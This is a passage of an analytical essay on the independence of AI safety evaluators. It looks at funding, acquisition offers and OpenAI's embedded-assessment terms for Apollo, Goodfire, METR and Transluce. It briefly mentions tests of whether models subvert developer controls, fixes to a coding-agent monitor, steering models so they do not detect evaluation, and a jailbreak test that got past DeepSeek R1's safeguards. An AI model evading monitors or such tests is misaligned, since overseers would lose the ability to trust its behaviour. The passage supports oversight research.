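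Whoever is right, this is basic research with no obvious customer. Altman's interest in it suggests that OpenAI was willing to pay for a team and the chance of a breakthrough, more than for a product with proven sales. Even if Goodfire had 100 employees, the price would have been $50 million per employee. The price is therefore weak evidence of how many businesses want interpretability tools.

The possibility of a sale at $5 billion helps explain how Goodfire's investors could make money. The critic on LessWrong was puzzled that they seemed to have no path to profit except through frontier training. At $5 billion, the 12 percent stake sold in the Series B would have been worth about $600 million, four times what the investors had paid less than a year earlier. They could have earned that from a single buyer, without Goodfire finding the thousands of customers it would need to justify the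 price through revenue.

### Whether venture capital caused the turn to applied work

McGrath left DeepMind to do applied research before Goodfire had raised any money, so venture funding can't have given him the idea. But it may have affected which interpretability researchers got funded. A fund like Lightspeed would have had little reason to back a team that only wanted to publish papers. Investors can make a field more applied by choosing whom to fund, without changing any researcher's plans.

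The investors' influence is easier to see in the move into biology. Scientific organisations that train their own models can let Goodfire inspect those models, whereas frontier developers guard theirs closely. Nanda thought Goodfire could most easily make money from customers who train their own models or use open ones, and that reliable scientific discoveries could be lucrative. AI safety donors would have had little reason to pay for a search for Alzheimer's markers. Still, McGrath's chess research shows that he was interested in learning from models before he had investors to satisfy.

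Goodfire also continued to do basic research, publishing its work on neurons after the Series B. With $150 million, it can afford some projects that no customer has asked for. As at Apollo, that may change when it next has to raise money.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar turn on December 3, 2026, moving its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). The team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, but was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

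Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has also changed direction. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends that interpretability researchers choose important problems that suit their skills and that they can study on today's models. One of his examples is steering a model during safety evaluations so that it doesn't think it is being tested. Goodfire's first product was based on the same technique.

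Neither team had to show a start-up's investors that it could find customers. The comparison is imperfect because both work for companies that sell AI, and Anthropic has investors of its own. But if three teams with different funding all moved towards practical uses, the difficulty of the science is probably a large part of the reason, and Goodfire would have faced that difficulty with grant funding too.

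The teams differ more in what they apply interpretability to than in their turn to applied work. Anthropic's team turned to the safety of Anthropic's own models, while Goodfire divides its effort between training methods, monitoring and outside partners' scientific models. Venture funding seems to explain Goodfire's choice of applications better than its turn to applied work.

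## Independence: evaluators paid or hosted by the developers they assess

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire examine the internals of its models, a few months after OpenAI's leaders had considered buying the company. If Goodfire's researchers find something embarrassing, they will have to report it to a customer that might buy their company for billions of dollars. Other evaluators have less to gain from a developer, but all of them need something from it. Nonprofits can't be sold and some refuse payment, but they still need a developer's permission to study its unreleased models.

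### How a developer can influence an evaluator

Most of the evaluations on Apollo's public list were for OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped working with Apollo after a harsh report, Apollo would lose that work, and both companies know this without anyone making a threat. Apollo could avoid the loss without falsifying anything, by choosing a test that the model was likely to pass or agreeing to leave an awkward question out of the assessment. Readers would see accurate results but wouldn't know that a question was missing.

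Financial auditors have a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them, but a listed company can't stop being audited because its auditor is critical. A frontier developer can go without an audit at least until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and even then it will presumably choose its own auditor.

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer in a dispute with METR could therefore withdraw some of the resources METR uses in its work.

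METR also lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which Chinese companies had released for anyone to download. METR can test a model without permission once the public can download or use it, but it needs the developer's permission to test one before release.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, gets much of its money from developers' employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 percent of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32 percent from Anthropic employees. The donations came without conditions, and the developers themselves gave nothing. An individual donor is also less likely than a company to punish a bad result. Still, 38 percent is a lot to receive from the staff of two companies, particularly if most of the donors' wealth is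 in their employers' shares.

The hope of a sale is the only pressure unique to companies. No testing fee could match the $5 billion or more that OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, although a developer can still offer jobs to its staff. OpenAI's published protocols for outside assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which in other industries usually limit how soon someone can move between an auditor and its client.

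### The terms inside OpenAI

In OpenAI's embedded assessments, outsiders work inside the company. The first participants were two companies, Apollo and Goodfire, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's. The table also uses METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes the disclosure rules of an earlier exercise with several developers.

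| | Apollo (company) | Goodfire (company) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training and monitoring records, approved staff | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Samples of checkpoints and records from one large training run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
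| Duration | Four months, six people | Unclear | Unclear; the first phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | The public, by METR's stated aim | The public and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Publication | Two reports; staff conversations only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the finding itself | Findings as the work progresses | Unclear | One report under Transluce's editorial control; no results on internal-only models |
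| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | In the earlier exercise, developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Payment and conflicts | Policy of charging market rates; recusal of staff with a financial interest | Payment unclear; Anthropic is a shareholder | No payment; free access and tokens | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace; donor shares disclosed |

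Although Apollo is a company and Transluce is a nonprofit, their terms are fairly similar. Apollo has more time, and Transluce has published more about its conditions. Goodfire differs from the others mainly in who will read its findings.

Assessors seem to have stronger rights to publish now than in the contract excerpts OpenAI released in November 2025. Under those terms, assessors had to submit their research for written approval, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. OpenAI described its reviews as checks for confidentiality and accuracy, but the wording gave it a veto. Under the pilot's terms, Apollo can publish an unfavourable conclusion even if OpenAI removes some of the evidence, and can explain how the removal affects what readers can judge.

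The older contracts also restricted assessors to non-commercial uses of their own results. Such a clause would matter little to METR, but it could stop a company from using its findings in a product without further permission. It is unclear whether the embedded assessments have the same restriction.

Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it lets OpenAI block the publication of true statements that no written record supports.

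The main restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results on internal-only models, which the public has no other way to test, though the board committee will get the full version. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer could stretch them to exclude a critic. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation can make the final decision.

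The best protection for Transluce's independence may be its right to report every access request that OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce will also document its evaluation conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. OpenAI has a reason to approve requests, since readers will see any refusal beside the conclusions it affected.

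In the February to March exercise, METR gave each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Even so, in November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is only one example, and outsiders can't see what other evaluators agreed to leave out.

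### The September pledge and what followed

In September, Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on September 22 OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wanted assessors to work to. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when nobody could exploit the finding, such as evidence that a developer skipped a safety test.

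Apollo Research had also called for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

The November terms gave outsiders much less access than employees have. Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

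Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI gets in touch, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. An employee with a serious concern might well not raise it under those conditions. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that none of the four had access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

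OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI is sharing things that outside evaluators have rarely seen, such as training records and behaviour flagged by its monitors. But an employee can also learn things informally, by looking into a neighbouring project or overhearing an argument. Mowshowitz thought the programme fell short of the pledge but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

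In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026), Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI said the pilot gave Apollo models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing.

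The disagreement seems to be more about how much of OpenAI's work Apollo's evidence covers than about the kinds of evidence it can see. With complete records for one part of a training run, Apollo could draw some conclusions about that part, but it couldn't tell whether a problem arose elsewhere in the run or in another model. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice, but even careful work within its limits could leave it unable to answer.

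An inconclusive answer could be useful if Apollo Research explained what missing evidence kept it from reaching a conclusion. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to it an essential part of the pilot. But OpenAI could still point out that it had hosted four assessors, and few people will read the limitations section of a technical report.

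Apollo criticised its host in public less than three weeks after announcing the pilot, which is fairly good evidence that the relationship hasn't silenced it. It had also accepted terms it considered below its own standard for a credible evaluation. Refusing would have left it with even less access, and a first pilot may lead to a better second one. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow their own pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The prospect of further work gives an evaluator some reason to be agreeable during a pilot.

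### Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs and improve its models' alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

Contract work might improve safety more than a public report, because the results go directly to the people who can change the model. But it gives outsiders less evidence about whether to trust OpenAI, because a consultant's role is to help the client solve a problem rather than to tell others whether the client has solved it. Probably only three of OpenAI's four assessors should therefore count as outside checks.

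The two roles would conflict more seriously if Goodfire later gave a public verdict on a model it had helped to train, because it would be judging its own advice. US law bars accounting firms from designing the accounting systems of listed companies they audit, for much the same reason. Apollo has a milder version of this problem. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and it is helping to fix weaknesses in OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. Apollo could reduce the conflict by assigning its assessments of OpenAI to staff who had no part in that work.

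### Apollo's conflict rules, applied to Goodfire

Apollo Research set out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), about two months before it became a company. It generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price, and it refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. Outside those contracts, it won't take grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation can't take part in its evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

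An evaluator that refuses any payment, as METR does, may not be more independent than one that charges a market price, because an evaluator that works for free needs money from somewhere else. Some of Transluce's money comes from developers' employees. A market price also makes favours easier to spot, because a payment far above it would look like a gift. But this market has only a few large buyers and its contracts are often confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the normal price is.

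Goodfire probably meets the rules on payment, since OpenAI's stated policy is never to tie payment to results. It is unclear what OpenAI pays Goodfire. Like any evaluator, including Apollo, Goodfire could still hope that a successful project would lead to a larger contract.

Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire's Series A. If Goodfire followed Apollo's rule on investments, it could not have taken that money while evaluating Anthropic or expecting to. Goodfire's work at OpenAI doesn't break the rule, because OpenAI isn't the investor.

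Anthropic owns part of Goodfire and is a close rival of OpenAI, so it would benefit if OpenAI looked careless. Goodfire will also see confidential details of how OpenAI trains its models, which Anthropic would presumably like to know. A contract can forbid sharing them, and OpenAI evidently wasn't worried enough to choose someone else. Still, Apollo's published rules don't cover money from a competitor of the company being evaluated.

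When Transluce publishes findings about a system, its rule is to disclose any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or their employees. Under the same rule, Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake in the company whenever it published findings about OpenAI's models. Transluce's own report on OpenAI would have to disclose funding from Anthropic's employees, who gave Transluce more than five times as much in 2025 as OpenAI's employees did. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict of interest into account, but it doesn't remove it.

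Under Apollo's recusal rule, Goodfire would also have to check whether the people it has hired from OpenAI still own shares in the company, as former employees of start-ups often do. Anyone who did would have to stay out of the assessment. Transluce's rule also covers significant interests held through a spouse or dependent.

Neither set of rules directly addresses the possibility that the developer will buy the evaluator. Goodfire employees who own Goodfire shares would profit from a sale to OpenAI, even if they had never owned OpenAI shares. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. This suggests some independence, because a company eager to please OpenAI would probably have accepted. But the shareholders now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and a later board could decide to sell.

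Apollo has the same gap. Its rules would stop OpenAI from buying a small stake, but an offer for the whole company may not count as the kind of "investment" they forbid. As a public benefit corporation, Apollo could reject such an offer for the sake of its mission, but the law wouldn't require it to. An evaluator could close the gap by promising not to discuss a sale with any developer during an assessment or for a year or two afterwards. Investors might object, because developers are among the most likely buyers.

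### Testing and security firms that sold themselves

Several AI security companies have already found buyers. In August 2024, Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses and sold software to protect them. Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI in April 2025. In September 2025, F5 announced a deal to buy CalypsoAI, and Check Point announced one to buy Lakera, one of the four AI security firms on McAleese's list.

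Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI. Both buyers sell networking or security products and don't train frontier models, so the deals didn't put the testers under the control of a company whose models they were likely to judge. Some outside testing continued. In January 2025, Robust Intelligence researchers at Cisco and academic colleagues published a test in which all 50 of their harmful prompts got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1. Cisco also used Robust Intelligence's technology in AI Defense, a security product for businesses, and Palo Alto Networks added Protect AI's tools to its own AI security platform. Public testing was partly a way to advertise these products.

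Promptfoo's sale raises a more direct conflict of interest because the buyer was a frontier developer. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire the company, eight months after Promptfoo's $18.4 million Series A. Promptfoo had built a free, open-source tool for testing and comparing AI applications, including those that run on models from OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI planned to add the technology to its platform for business agents and said that the open-source project would continue.

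A business that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and Google is now relying on software that OpenAI owns. Because the code is public, other programmers can check it for unfair tests and make their own version if they find any, but they can't see which tests OpenAI decided not to build. Promptfoo's customers at least know who owns it, whereas an evaluator that privately hopes to be bought can appear independent until it accepts an offer.
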